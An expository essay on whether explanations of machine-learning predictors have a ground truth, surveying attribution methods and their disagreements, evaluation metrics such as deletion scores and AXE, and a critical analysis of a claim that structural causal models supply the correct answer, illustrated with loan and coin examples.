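# Does explainable AI lack a ground truth, or does a causal model supply one?

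## What does an explanation of an AI system explain, and what is a causal model?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained systems intelligible to people. The system is usually a predictor, written f, which is a program that learns from past examples to turn inputs, such as the entries on a form, into an output, such as a score. Researchers have proposed many methods for explaining predictors, and different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same one. A common diagnosis is that XAI lacks a ground truth, a correct answer against which to score an explanation. Amir-Hossein Karimi (2026) disputes this in *Position*. He argues that a correct answer exists, though it may be hard to find, and that the causal model of the system being explained determines it. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what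 the explanation is about and which causal model is meant.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a predictor trained on its records of earlier applicants, and refuses anyone who scores below 80. One applicant scores 64, so the bank refuses her. She, or a regulator on her behalf, might ask why the bank's records look the way they do, for instance why most of the successful applicants in them are men. She might ask how the predictor gets from the entries on a form to a score. Or she might ask why the bank refused her in particular, and what would have had to be different for her to get the loan.

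The explanation target, the thing that an explanation is about, depends on the question. The question about men has the data as its target, and its answer lies in wages, who applied and how loan officers used to choose. That answer would stay the same if the bank deleted the predictor. The question about forms and scores has the predictor as its target, and an engineer could answer it without studying the borrowers. The applicant's question about her own refusal has a single decision as its target. Karimi sorts XAI methods by these targets, and uses "decision" to mean any output for a given input. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) also distinguish auditing a predictor from learning about the phenomenon it models, and they complain that many papers propose an explanation technique without stating its purpose.

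Methods aimed at the data include statistical tools such as clustering, which groups similar records. For predictors and their outputs, the best-known family is feature attribution, which scores each input's importance. LIME, a popular version, feeds the predictor many altered copies of one application and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores. The formula's weights are the explanation. SHAP divides the gap between this applicant's score and the average score among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Saliency maps do something similar for images by highlighting the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have flipped the decision, such as a higher income. Researchers who study circuits look inside a neural network for the group of components that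 carries out a particular task, often by overwriting one component's activity and seeing how the output changes.

### Why no label comes with an explanation

In supervised learning, the usual way to train a predictor of this kind, every training example includes the correct answer, called the label. In the bank's file on an old loan, the label records whether the borrower repaid. Engineers can set some files aside, run the predictor on them, and count how often its output disagrees with the label, all without a theory of lending.

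Explanations have no such entry. The file records that a borrower defaulted but not why. It also doesn't record why the predictor gives that borrower a low score, since the predictor did not exist when the clerk closed the file. Freiesleben and König call a ground truth the central element that supervised learning has and XAI generally lacks. People could supply the missing labels by marking the words or parts of an image that they think are relevant, and some benchmarks use such markings. But these people do not see the predictor's calculations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that such markings reflect human expectations rather than the actual logic of the decision. An explanation method could therefore match the markings closely and still misdescribe the predictor.

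It is also unclear what the missing label should describe. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes a ground truth about the process that generated the data from a ground truth about which inputs influence the predictor. Suppose the bank's predictor relies heavily on postcode, which correlated with default in the old records but has no effect on anyone's ability to repay. A correct account of defaulting would give postcode no importance, while a correct account of the predictor would give it a great deal, because faithfulness (how well an explanation reflects what the predictor computes) requires reporting what the predictor uses, even if using it isn't sensible. Most evaluations of explanation methods are concerned with the predictor.

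### Structural causal models

The kind of causal model that Karimi has in mind is a structural causal model, or SCM, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, an SCM consists of

- a set V of variables whose values the model accounts for;
- a set U of outside influences, which the model takes as they come;
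- one equation for each variable in V, of the form V_i = g_i(parents of V_i, U_i), where the parents are those other variables in V that directly cause V_i;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the outside influences.

In each equation, the right-hand side causes the left, and not the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, the flame determines how much it cooks. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable on the right-hand side of an equation to the variable on the left. Here the arrows form a chain from knob to gas to flame to meat, with other arrows leading into it from the gas connection, the igniter and the placement of the meat. The graph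 holds less information than the equations, because it shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter but doesn't give the formula.

An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable to a value from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. Formally, it replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose the knob is on high and the meat is coming out well done. If someone forces the flame to low by some means that bypasses the gas supply, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays on high. By contrast, someone who merely sees a low flame has reason to think that the knob is on low.

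Seeing and doing can lead to opposite conclusions, as an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. A quarter of a population is naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant people develop a certain symptom, and doctors who see the symptom usually prescribe a drug. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the others. In the records, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if the official gave it to no one. The drug looks effective in the records because most of the people who took it were resistant.

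Questions of association are about what goes with what in the data (the 74 and the 32 per cent). Questions of intervention are about what would happen under do(X=x) (the 25 and the 40 per cent). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in the same case had something been different. In the example, the drug would have saved about 2 per cent of the patients who went without it and died. No experiment could measure that figure directly, because nobody can go back and give those patients the drug, but the equations and P(U) together determine it. Pearl calls these three levels the ladder of causation. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all SCMs, in a precise mathematical sense, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered.

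They also use "ground truth" to mean the SCM itself, the mechanisms that underlie the data. They ordinarily presume that these mechanisms exist, whether or not anyone can discover them, and Karimi's proposal builds on the same presumption. They add that in many practical settings there is essentially no hope of writing down the full SCM.

### Computing a counterfactual, and a pair of coins

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, sets out a procedure in three steps. The first, abduction, uses what actually happened to infer the outside influences in this case, or at least to update their probabilities. The second, action, replaces the equation for the variable in question with the hypothetical value. The third, prediction, solves the altered equations using what the first step found about the outside influences. Because these influences carry over from the actual case to the imagined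 one, the answer concerns a particular patient or applicant rather than an average over everybody.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) builds larger results from a small example that shows how much depends on the equations. Let X and U be independent fair coins, each landing 0 or 1, with X visible and U hidden. In causal model 1, Y = U. In causal model 2, Y = X XOR U, so Y is 0 when the coins match and 1 when they differ. Now take a case in which X = 0 and Y = 0, and ask what Y would have been if X had been 1.

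| | Causal model 1: Y = U | Causal model 2: Y = X XOR U |
|---|---|---|
| Data | all four pairs (X, Y) equally common | all four pairs (X, Y) equally common |
| Y under do(X=0) | 0 or 1 with equal chance | 0 or 1 with equal chance |
| Y under do(X=1) | 0 or 1 with equal chance | 0 or 1 with equal chance |
| Step 1: infer U from X=0, Y=0 | U = 0 | U = 0 |
| Step 2: change the variable | X = 1 | X = 1 |
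| Step 3: recompute Y | 0 | 1 |

The two causal models predict the same data and the same experimental results because comparing anything with a fair, independent coin flip gives a 50/50 result. But one model implies that changing X would not have changed the outcome in this case, while the other implies that it would have.

Let X be which of two branches handled a loan application and Y be whether the branch granted it. Under causal model 1, the branch is irrelevant to every applicant. Under causal model 2, each applicant would have had the opposite result at the other branch. Both models predict the same approval rate at the two branches, so comparing the rates can't show which model is right, even if applicants are randomly assigned to branches. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar example, credited to Pearl, about bets on a coin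 toss. In one game the player wins by guessing the toss correctly, and in the other the player wins on heads whatever the guess. The average benefit of guessing heads over tails is zero in both games, but only in the first would a different guess have changed the result.

In *Position*, another position paper, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) urge interpretability researchers to adopt three terms from statistics that describe this problem. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, here the value that Y would have taken in this case had X been 1. An estimand is identifiable when the available evidence and assumptions fix a single answer, and this one is not. The two causal models belong to one equivalence class, a set of models that cannot be told apart using the evidence, and more evidence of the same kind does not shrink the class. Emadi shows that with m separate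 pairs of this sort, 2^m causal models agree on all the data and on the result of every intervention that sets variables to fixed values, yet give 2^m different sets of counterfactual answers. Observing U, or rerunning the very same case with X changed, would settle the question. Neither is possible for a borrower's life, but both often are for a computer program.

### The world's causal model and the predictor's

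A predictor is itself a causal system. Its variables are the inputs, the intermediate results and the output, its equations are the steps of the program, and its causal graph is the computation graph. Karimi suggests that in a neural network, the outside influences are the particular input and any randomness in the run. An engineer can record all of these, change one quantity and run the program again, so the puzzle of the coins does not arise when the engineer can specify the change exactly.

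All three levels of question also apply to what happens inside the program. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with a language model that sometimes refuses a request. One can ask whether a pattern of internal activity goes along with refusals, whether forcing the pattern changes how often the model refuses, and whether a particular change in the activity would have made the model refuse one harmful prompt that it answered.

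The predictor's causal model describes the predictor, not the world. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use separate symbols for the true feature of a person or object and the number entered into the algorithm. They observe that the inputs cause the output whatever the causal relations outside the computer, which may even run the other way. For example, in a program that diagnoses an infection from a patient's temperature, the temperature causes the diagnosis, even though the infection causes the temperature in the patient's body. Typing in a lower temperature therefore changes the diagnosis, but cooling the patient does not cure the infection.

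*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists mistaking causation inside a predictor for causation in the world among the field's persistent errors. Some methods are meant to explain causation in the world. *FADO* (2026) ranks features by the effect of manipulating them in the process that generates the data, rather than by their usefulness for prediction, and the two rankings can differ. Karimi uses separate symbols for the predictor and the causal model of the world. He uses the world's SCM to answer the question about male applicants and the predictor's SCM to answer questions about internal architecture.

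Questions about a single decision can draw on both. Suppose the bank's predictor computes f = income + 2 × savings, in thousands, and the cut-off is 80. The refused applicant earns 40 and has saved 12, so her score is 64. Would she have got the loan with an income of 50? In the predictor's causal model, income and savings are separate inputs, so changing her income to 50 leaves her savings at 12. Her score would be 74, and the bank would still refuse her.

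But people who earn more tend to save more. Suppose savings = 0.5 × income + U, where U covers everything else that affects how much a person saves. Her savings of 12 on an income of 40 imply that U = −8. If we set her income to 50 and keep U the same, her savings become 17. The same predictor then gives 50 + 34 = 84, and she gets the loan. Both calculations are correct, but the first changes only the income on the form, while the second includes the effect that a better-paid job would have on her savings.

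## Why do many researchers say that explanations have no ground truth?

Researchers who write that explanations have no ground truth may mean any of three things. Some mean that nobody has labelled the correct explanations. Others mean that a correct explanation exists but nobody can observe it. Still others mean that there is no single correct explanation. More labelling could help with the first problem and better instruments with the second, but neither would help with the third.

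It isn't always clear which claim a paper is making. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, write that a ground truth such as the true feature importances is "typically unavailable" in practice. They seem to regard it as hidden, because they suggest that methods applied to a complex predictor may miss "the true explanation" and produce "differently false explanations". Karimi also regards the answer as hidden. By contrast, Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, write that no universal ground truth exists for the correctness of explanations. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, come close to making all three claims. They complain of absent labels and call the ground truth for real images "fundamentally ill-defined",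 but part of their reason is that nobody knows the network's internal logic in advance, which would make the ground truth unknown but not necessarily ill-defined.

The bank's predictor from the previous section, f = income + 2 × savings, shows that there can be several answers even when nothing is hidden. The refused applicant earns 40 and has saved 12, so she scores 64. Suppose that the average applicant earns 45 and has saved 10, for a score of 65. Three common methods give her inputs these importances:

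| Method | What it computes | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | how fast the score changes as the input changes | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × Input | that rate multiplied by her own figure | 40 | 24 |
| SHAP (treating the inputs as independent) | her difference from the average applicant, in points of score | −5 | +4 |

Gradient ranks savings first, while SHAP and Gradient × Input rank income first. But SHAP gives her income a negative score, meaning that it counted against her, and Gradient × Input gives it a large positive one. Anyone can read the formula and check the arithmetic, so the conflict comes from the word "importance", which could mean any of the three quantities.

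### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviewees counted two explanations as conflicting if they differed in which features ranked highest, in the order of those features, or in whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. Twenty-four thought that raw importance scores couldn't be compared across methods.

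The researchers then ran six methods on predictors for four datasets. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), feed the predictor altered inputs. The other four use gradients: Gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one). On a neural network that scored criminal defendants as high or low risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

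Krishna and colleagues suspect that explanation methods disagree because complex predictors are harder to approximate. Complexity may well contribute, but two of their findings suggest that it isn't the only cause. On the tabular data, Gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. One would expect this pattern if one pair measures rates of change and the other measures contributions to the total. The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, on some measures about as much as they did about the neural network. A hidden mechanism can't explain that disagreement, because logistic regression is a simple predictor whose weights anyone can read.

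In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people from universities and industry pairs of explanations from different methods and asked which they would rely on. Participants who saw a disagreement chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time when it was an option, and Gradient × Input 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. The paper's best-known figure is that 86 per cent of practitioners resolve disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to. That figure comes from 14 people, of whom 7 had personal rules, 5 had no method and 2 used some measure of quality.

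Newer work has run into the same problem. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four explanation methods to one prediction that a patient had diabetes. The patient's body mass index counted towards the diagnosis under LIME and against it under SHAP. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training predictors so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare practitioners from having to choose between methods, though two methods can agree and both be wrong.

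Elangovan and Ting found that the choice of method can also change conclusions about the predictor itself. They trained three image-recognition networks in two phases to diagnose chest X-rays, and measured how far each network's saliency maps from late in the first phase overlapped with those from late in the second. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. With a method called LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With the related Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 came first, with 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. A hospital that wanted the network with the most stable explanations would therefore choose differently depending on the method. ResNet50V2 came last both times, however, so they overstate the result when they call the reversal "complete" in one place. The result is a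 good reason to name the method when reporting stability. It is weaker evidence that no correct explanation exists, because a correct map should change if the network's reasoning changes, and the experiment could not separate such changes from effects of the method.

### Maps that barely change when the weights are random

Even without a ground truth, one can require that an explanation of a predictor depend on the predictor. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps meet this requirement. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. At each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network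 trained on the correct labels.

When the researchers randomised the network's weights, the maps from Gradient and GradCAM changed substantially. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, hardly changed, and neither did those from Guided GradCAM, which builds on it. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were harder to judge. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the prediction now often counted against it. Some of the maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the network.

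A method that fails the weight test cannot show what a network has learned, but passing is much weaker evidence about a method. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass because its map would change whenever the weights did, yet the map would explain nothing. Even a failure may depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed, and the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer Gradient to Guided Backpropagation.

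### Axioms

Karimi writes that researchers had to turn to axioms because they lacked ground truth explanations. Axioms are general conditions that any good explanation should meet. A typical axiom, completeness, requires the importances to add up to the difference between the actual output and the output for a baseline input. Integrated Gradients satisfies it. If the baseline is an empty form, with zero income and zero savings, the method gives the loan applicant 40 for income and 24 for savings, which add up to her score of 64. If the baseline is the average applicant, it gives −5 and +4, which add up to −1, the difference between her score and the average applicant's.

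Both explanations satisfy the axiom exactly, but they differ on whether her income helped her. Axioms can rule out methods (Gradient's 1 and 2 add up to neither total), but this one doesn't determine the baseline. Adding more axioms may not settle the matter either because, as Elangovan and Ting note, a no-free-lunch theorem shows that no attribution method is faithful in every case.

### Scoring explanations by deletion

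The most common substitute for ground truth is a faithfulness score based on deletion. The tester removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If the explanation is right, removing those inputs should change the output a lot, and removing the lowest-ranked inputs should change it little. The tester can do this for any predictor she can run, without knowing how it works.

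But she has to decide what removing an input means. Setting the applicant's income to zero lowers the score by 40, and setting savings to zero lowers it by 24, so an explanation that ranks income first does better. If she instead raises each by 1, the score rises by 1 for income and by 2 for savings, so an explanation that ranks savings first does better. Gradient × Input does better on the first test and Gradient on the second, because each test measures exactly what the corresponding method computes.

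Rawal and colleagues show that this circularity is general. Let x be the actual input, n an altered copy of it and I the list of importances. Many scores measure how closely the formula f(x) + I · (n − x) matches the predictor's real output f(n) over many altered copies. For any such score, one can define an explanation method that picks the I with the smallest error, and by definition no other method can beat it. If the copies differ from x by random noise and the error is squared, that method is LIME. As the noise shrinks towards zero, it becomes Gradient. If the copies replace some of the inputs by their averages, with suitable weights, it becomes SHAP. A score of this kind therefore can't provide a neutral comparison of LIME and SHAP. It still measures something real, because anyone can check the predictor's output on an altered input. Someone who has already decided which alterations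 matter can use the score to see how well an explanation accounts for their effects.

Deletion can also produce inputs unlike any in the predictor's training data. According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, removing a feature from real data usually means replacing it with an estimate or a perturbation, which may introduce artefacts. For example, greying out part of a photograph may change the output because of the grey patch itself, not because the content under it is missing.

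Some scores also rate useless maps highly. Average Drop keeps the parts of an image that a map highlights, dims the rest, and gives the map a good score if the network remains confident. A map that highlights every pixel therefore gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues tested a map that set one pixel to 0, another to 1, and all the others to 0.5. On 1,000 photographs and four networks, this map did about as well as real methods on Average Drop, and also on ADCC, a combined score that researchers had designed to prevent this problem. Another score, ROAD, did distinguish the map from real methods. It compares the effect of removing the most important pixels first with that of removing the least important first, and blends the altered regions into their surroundings. Better design therefore helps, though ROAD considers only how the pixels rank in importance, not how important each one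 is.

Another objection, from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, is that researchers often treat the drop in performance after deletion as a "gold-standard substitute" for correctness, even though it can single out suppressor variables. A suppressor variable is an input unrelated to the outcome that helps prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Suppose age has no bearing on default but affects another entry on the form that does predict default. The predictor may use age to subtract that effect, so deleting age makes its predictions worse. The score correctly shows that the predictor relies on age, but it will mislead someone who wants to know what is associated with default.

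### Asking people to mark the evidence

Human annotation comes closest to providing the missing labels, but the markings reflect what people expect. Comparing an explanation with them tests what the German research centre DFKI calls plausibility, as opposed to fidelity to the predictor. A predictor that gets the right answer may have learned an accidental pattern, or a sound reason that the annotators overlooked.

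Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them will learn to look for the cross. A map that highlights the cross is correct, but a doctor would mark it as wrong. A doctor could also mark a map as correct when it highlights the tumour and so hides the network's mistake.

The two kinds of test do give different results in practice. In ERASER, a benchmark in which people marked the evidence in texts, methods with good faithfulness scores often missed the marked words, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). We can't tell from the markings alone whether the method failed or the predictor was using other words. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that several predictors may give almost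 the same outputs while relying on different inputs. If each image has a single marking, the same explanation scores best for all of these predictors, even though an auditor may want the explanations in order to tell the predictors apart. Annotation is better suited to testing whether an explanation will make sense to its users.

### Scoring explanations without a ground truth

AXE, a framework that Rawal, Fu and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses neither annotation nor deletion. It is based on user studies suggesting that a useful explanation helps people predict the predictor's output. Suppose an explanation ranks income as the most important input for an applicant. AXE finds the applicants with the closest incomes, ignoring all other inputs, and checks whether the predictor gave them the same result as her. The explanation method's score is the share of cases in which the results match.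 An evaluator can also compare applicants on the top two or more inputs. Because AXE uses only real records, it never runs the predictor on an artificial input.

The researchers tested AXE on fairwashing, the practice of making a discriminatory predictor look fair. Their predictors used sex or race to decide on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so their explanations pointed to a harmless feature instead. In ten tests on lending and crime data, AXE always scored the truthful explanation higher, at 0.955 or more against at most 0.765 for the misleading ones. Two deletion-style scores were less reliable, with PGI failing in three of the tests and PGU in seven. PGI measures the change in output after disturbing the top-ranked inputs, and PGU does the same for the unimportant ones. The researchers knew which explanation was truthful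 because they had built the predictors, so they needed a ground truth to show that AXE works.

AXE has a blind spot too. It uses existing records to measure which inputs are good clues to the output, and these can include inputs that the predictor doesn't use. Suppose a bank's predictor uses only income, and applicants' savings closely track their incomes. People with similar savings will then have similar incomes and mostly get the same result, so an explanation that wrongly names savings will score almost as well as one that names income. Changing the two inputs separately would expose the error, but AXE avoids such experiments on principle.

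### Methods without a stated question

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this confusion to unclear problem formulations. The researchers used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined any objective for explanations. At least 45 per cent therefore claimed to test faithfulness without such a definition. These figures are approximate because the researchers checked only 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

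They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Those who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Over half of the respondents said they chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented, while 29 per cent cited rigorous research behind it. Forty-four per cent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. About three quarters still found explanations moderately or significantly helpful, but people who find them useful may have been more likely to respond.

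The paper argues that researchers have wrongly developed methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. LIME, for instance, requires the user to choose how far the altered copies can differ from the original, but nobody has specified what that choice means for the explanation. Tests of faithfulness have a similar problem. Randomising weights, deleting inputs and retraining the predictor without them each check something different, so a method can pass one test and fail another. In a blog post about the paper, Srinivas (2026) contrasts this with computer vision, where everybody agreed that better results on the ImageNet image-recognition challenge meant progress.

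One objection is that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory coming later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could at least measure whether predictions were improving, whereas XAI researchers have no such measure. This reply is persuasive, but the paper's diagnosis gives only limited support to the claim that there is no single correct explanation. If the problem is that nobody has defined "importance", then defining it might be enough to determine the correct explanation. In the loan example, each of the three methods gives the right answer to the question it addresses.

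The paper's main example of a clear objective is the counterfactual explanation. Anyone can check a proposed change to the input by running the predictor on the changed input. But even this objective does not specify whether the refused applicant's savings should rise along with her income.

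## How does the argument that a causal model supplies the ground truth work?

Karimi replaces the general demand for an explanation with six questions and argues that the true structural causal model (SCM) determines the answer to each. If so, one could in principle check whether an explanation is right by comparing it with what the SCM implies. According to his sufficiency theorem, anyone with the true SCM could answer all six questions, and according to his necessity theorem, anyone with a different SCM would get at least one wrong.

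Other researchers had already connected explanation with causation. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed work that joined the two fields, which had mostly developed separately, and found three perspectives. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, lists these as criticism of XAI from a causal standpoint, XAI as a help to causal research, and causality as a help to XAI. Karimi's paper belongs to the first and third. The University of Waterloo's profile *Amir-Hossein Karimi* lists several of his earlier papers on algorithmic recourse, which is advice to people on how to reverse an automated decision. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) similarly argues that explaining a predictor requires its behaviour to be stable when someone intervenes on meaningful variables.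 Karimi adds the claim to have proved that causal models are necessary and sufficient for XAI.

### Six questions and a standard for the answers

Karimi asks two questions about each explanation target and assigns each pair to one level of Pearl's ladder of causation.

| Target | Questions | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate the data? | Association |
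| Predictor | How does it turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Intervention |
| Single decision | Why this output for this input? Why would the output differ if the input had been different? | Counterfactual |

He counts an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model (SCM) implies, whether that is a distribution, the result of an intervention or a counterfactual.

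The questions match the levels only loosely. A question about a predictor's internal mechanisms can also be counterfactual, like the earlier one about a language model's refusal of a single prompt. And someone who asks why most of the bank's successful applicants are men presumably wants to know the causes, not just the associations. Karimi treats the questions about data as questions of association in the outline of his proof, but in the full proof he objects that data cannot show whether X affects Y through Z or Z affects them both. The necessity theorem depends partly on which reading of these questions one adopts.

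### What someone with the true SCM could work out

Suppose that the whole truth about the bank is as follows. Outside influences determine each applicant's income, savings = 0.5 × income + U, and the predictor computes f = income + 2 × savings. Someone who knows these equations, and how incomes and U vary among applicants, can answer the six questions in turn:

- To explain the distribution of the data, draw incomes and values of U at random, compute the savings and tally the results.
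- To find the underlying factors, read them off, since the SCM includes the outside influences and the equations through which they act.
- To see how the predictor turns inputs into outputs, follow the arithmetic from the two entries to the score.
- To see how its internal mechanisms work, do the same for the intermediate results. In a neural network these would be the hidden layers.
- To explain the refused applicant's score, infer U from her income and savings, and then trace how these values led to the score.
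- To find out what a different income would have done, keep the same U, change her income and recompute her savings and score.

The proof of the sufficiency theorem does the same in general terms. It is easy because Karimi defines the accurate answer as the one that the true SCM implies, so anyone who has the SCM can work it out. Researchers already knew that an SCM determines interventions and counterfactuals, so the theorem is not surprising. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, give a formula that assigns a probability to every counterfactual statement in any SCM without causal loops. Karimi also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. These make an SCM harder to discover but not harder to use, so the theorem does not need this assumption. P(U) can describe outside influences that vary together, and Chen and Du's formula covers them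 too.

A complete answer in Karimi's sense may still be uncertain. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) borrows an example from the statistician Philip Dawid in which each patient has two hidden numbers, the outcome without treatment and the outcome with it. Each number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. If an untreated patient had outcome c, the outcome with treatment has mean ρ × c and variance 1 − ρ². It would have been exactly c if ρ = 1, but if ρ = 0.5, knowing c reduces the variance only from 1 to 0.75, so even a doctor who knew the whole SCM could give this patient only a range of likely outcomes.

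### The assumption behind the necessity theorem

By the necessity theorem, a rival SCM that differs from the true one in at least one equation or in P(U) gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. Karimi assumes that the questions are "separating", which means that any two different SCMs in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one of them. The rival and the true SCM therefore give different answers to some question, and the rival's answer is wrong because the true SCM's answer is accurate by definition.

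The assumption therefore contains nearly all of the theorem's content. Karimi supports it by describing how a wrong SCM can mislead someone. It may imply a different distribution of data or, if it doesn't, different results under an intervention or, failing that, different counterfactuals. Such cases certainly occur. Two versions of Dawid's example with different values of ρ differ only in P(U), and we couldn't distinguish them using any medical records or randomised trials, yet they imply different things about the untreated patient. But this shows only that different SCMs can have different answers, whereas the theorem requires that they always do.

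In most of the full proof, which is in the paper's appendix, Karimi takes the questions one by one and argues that nobody could answer them from observational data alone. He is generally right about interventions and counterfactuals. This is a good reason to use causal knowledge, but it has no bearing on whether someone with a slightly wrong SCM must get at least one answer wrong.

### Two equations for one coin

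The assumption that SCMs with different equations have different answers to at least one question can fail. Let U be a hidden fair coin that lands 0 or 1, and let Y be the only visible variable, with Y = U in one SCM and Y = 1 − U in another. In both, Y is 0 half of the time and 1 half of the time, and if someone sets Y to a value, Y has that value. Data on Y, experiments on it and counterfactuals about it therefore give the same results in both SCMs.

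A single visible variable may be too few for a difference to show up, so let X be a second fair coin, visible and independent of U, and compare Y = X XOR U with Y = X XOR (1 − U). As with the earlier pair of coins, take a case where X = 0 and Y = 0, and ask what Y would have been if X had been 1.

| | Y = X XOR U | Y = X XOR (1 − U) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: infer U from X=0, Y=0 | U = 0 | U = 1 |
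| Step 2: change the variable | X = 1 | X = 1 |
| Step 3: recompute Y | 1 | 1 |

The inferred value of the hidden coin differs, but the counterfactual is the same.

Chen and Du proved the general result. Suppose each outside influence in one SCM has a counterpart in another, and their values can be paired one to one. Suppose also that the pairing preserves probabilities, and that the equations give the same results for paired values whatever the other variables are. Then the two SCMs agree on every observational, interventional and counterfactual query about the visible variables, because every possible outcome in one is also an outcome in the other, with the same probability and a different label for the hidden cause. In the coin example, the pairing matches 0 with 1 and 1 with 0. If the coin were biased and landed 1 with probability 0.3, the relabelled coin would have to land 1 with probability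 0.7. The two SCMs would then differ in both an equation and P(U) but still give the same answers.

Two SCMs can agree on every query even when the values of their hidden variables can't be matched one to one. Suppose Y is 1 if a hidden fair die shows an even number and 0 if it shows an odd one. A fair coin could replace the die without changing the answer to any query about Y, even though the die has six faces and the coin has two sides.

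The earlier equations, Y = U and Y = X XOR U, have different counterfactuals because turning one into the other means swapping the labels of the coin when X = 1 but not when X = 0. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) explains, using robotics, why such a relabelling changes the counterfactual. When we ask what would have happened if a robot had acted differently, we mean to hold fixed the hidden shove or friction that was actually present. A relabelling that depends on the robot's action would replace that shove with a different one.

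The counterexample limits the necessity theorem but does little harm to Karimi's main claim. Any SCM in the true SCM's equivalence class will do (here, the class contains the SCMs that imply the same answer to every causal query about the visible variables), so the answers are as definite as before. The theorem could instead require only an SCM from this class. That version is true if the six questions cover every causal query, but it then follows directly from the definition of the class.

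### Does one of the questions ask for U itself?

Karimi could reply that answering the question about underlying factors requires knowing U itself, not just facts about the visible variables. His full proof suggests this reading, because he answers that question by citing the outside influences and the equations. Let Y = 1 mean that a borrower defaulted and U = 1 that the borrower had fallen ill. Then Y = U means that the sick borrowers defaulted and Y = 1 − U means that the healthy ones did, which are different accounts of where the data came from.

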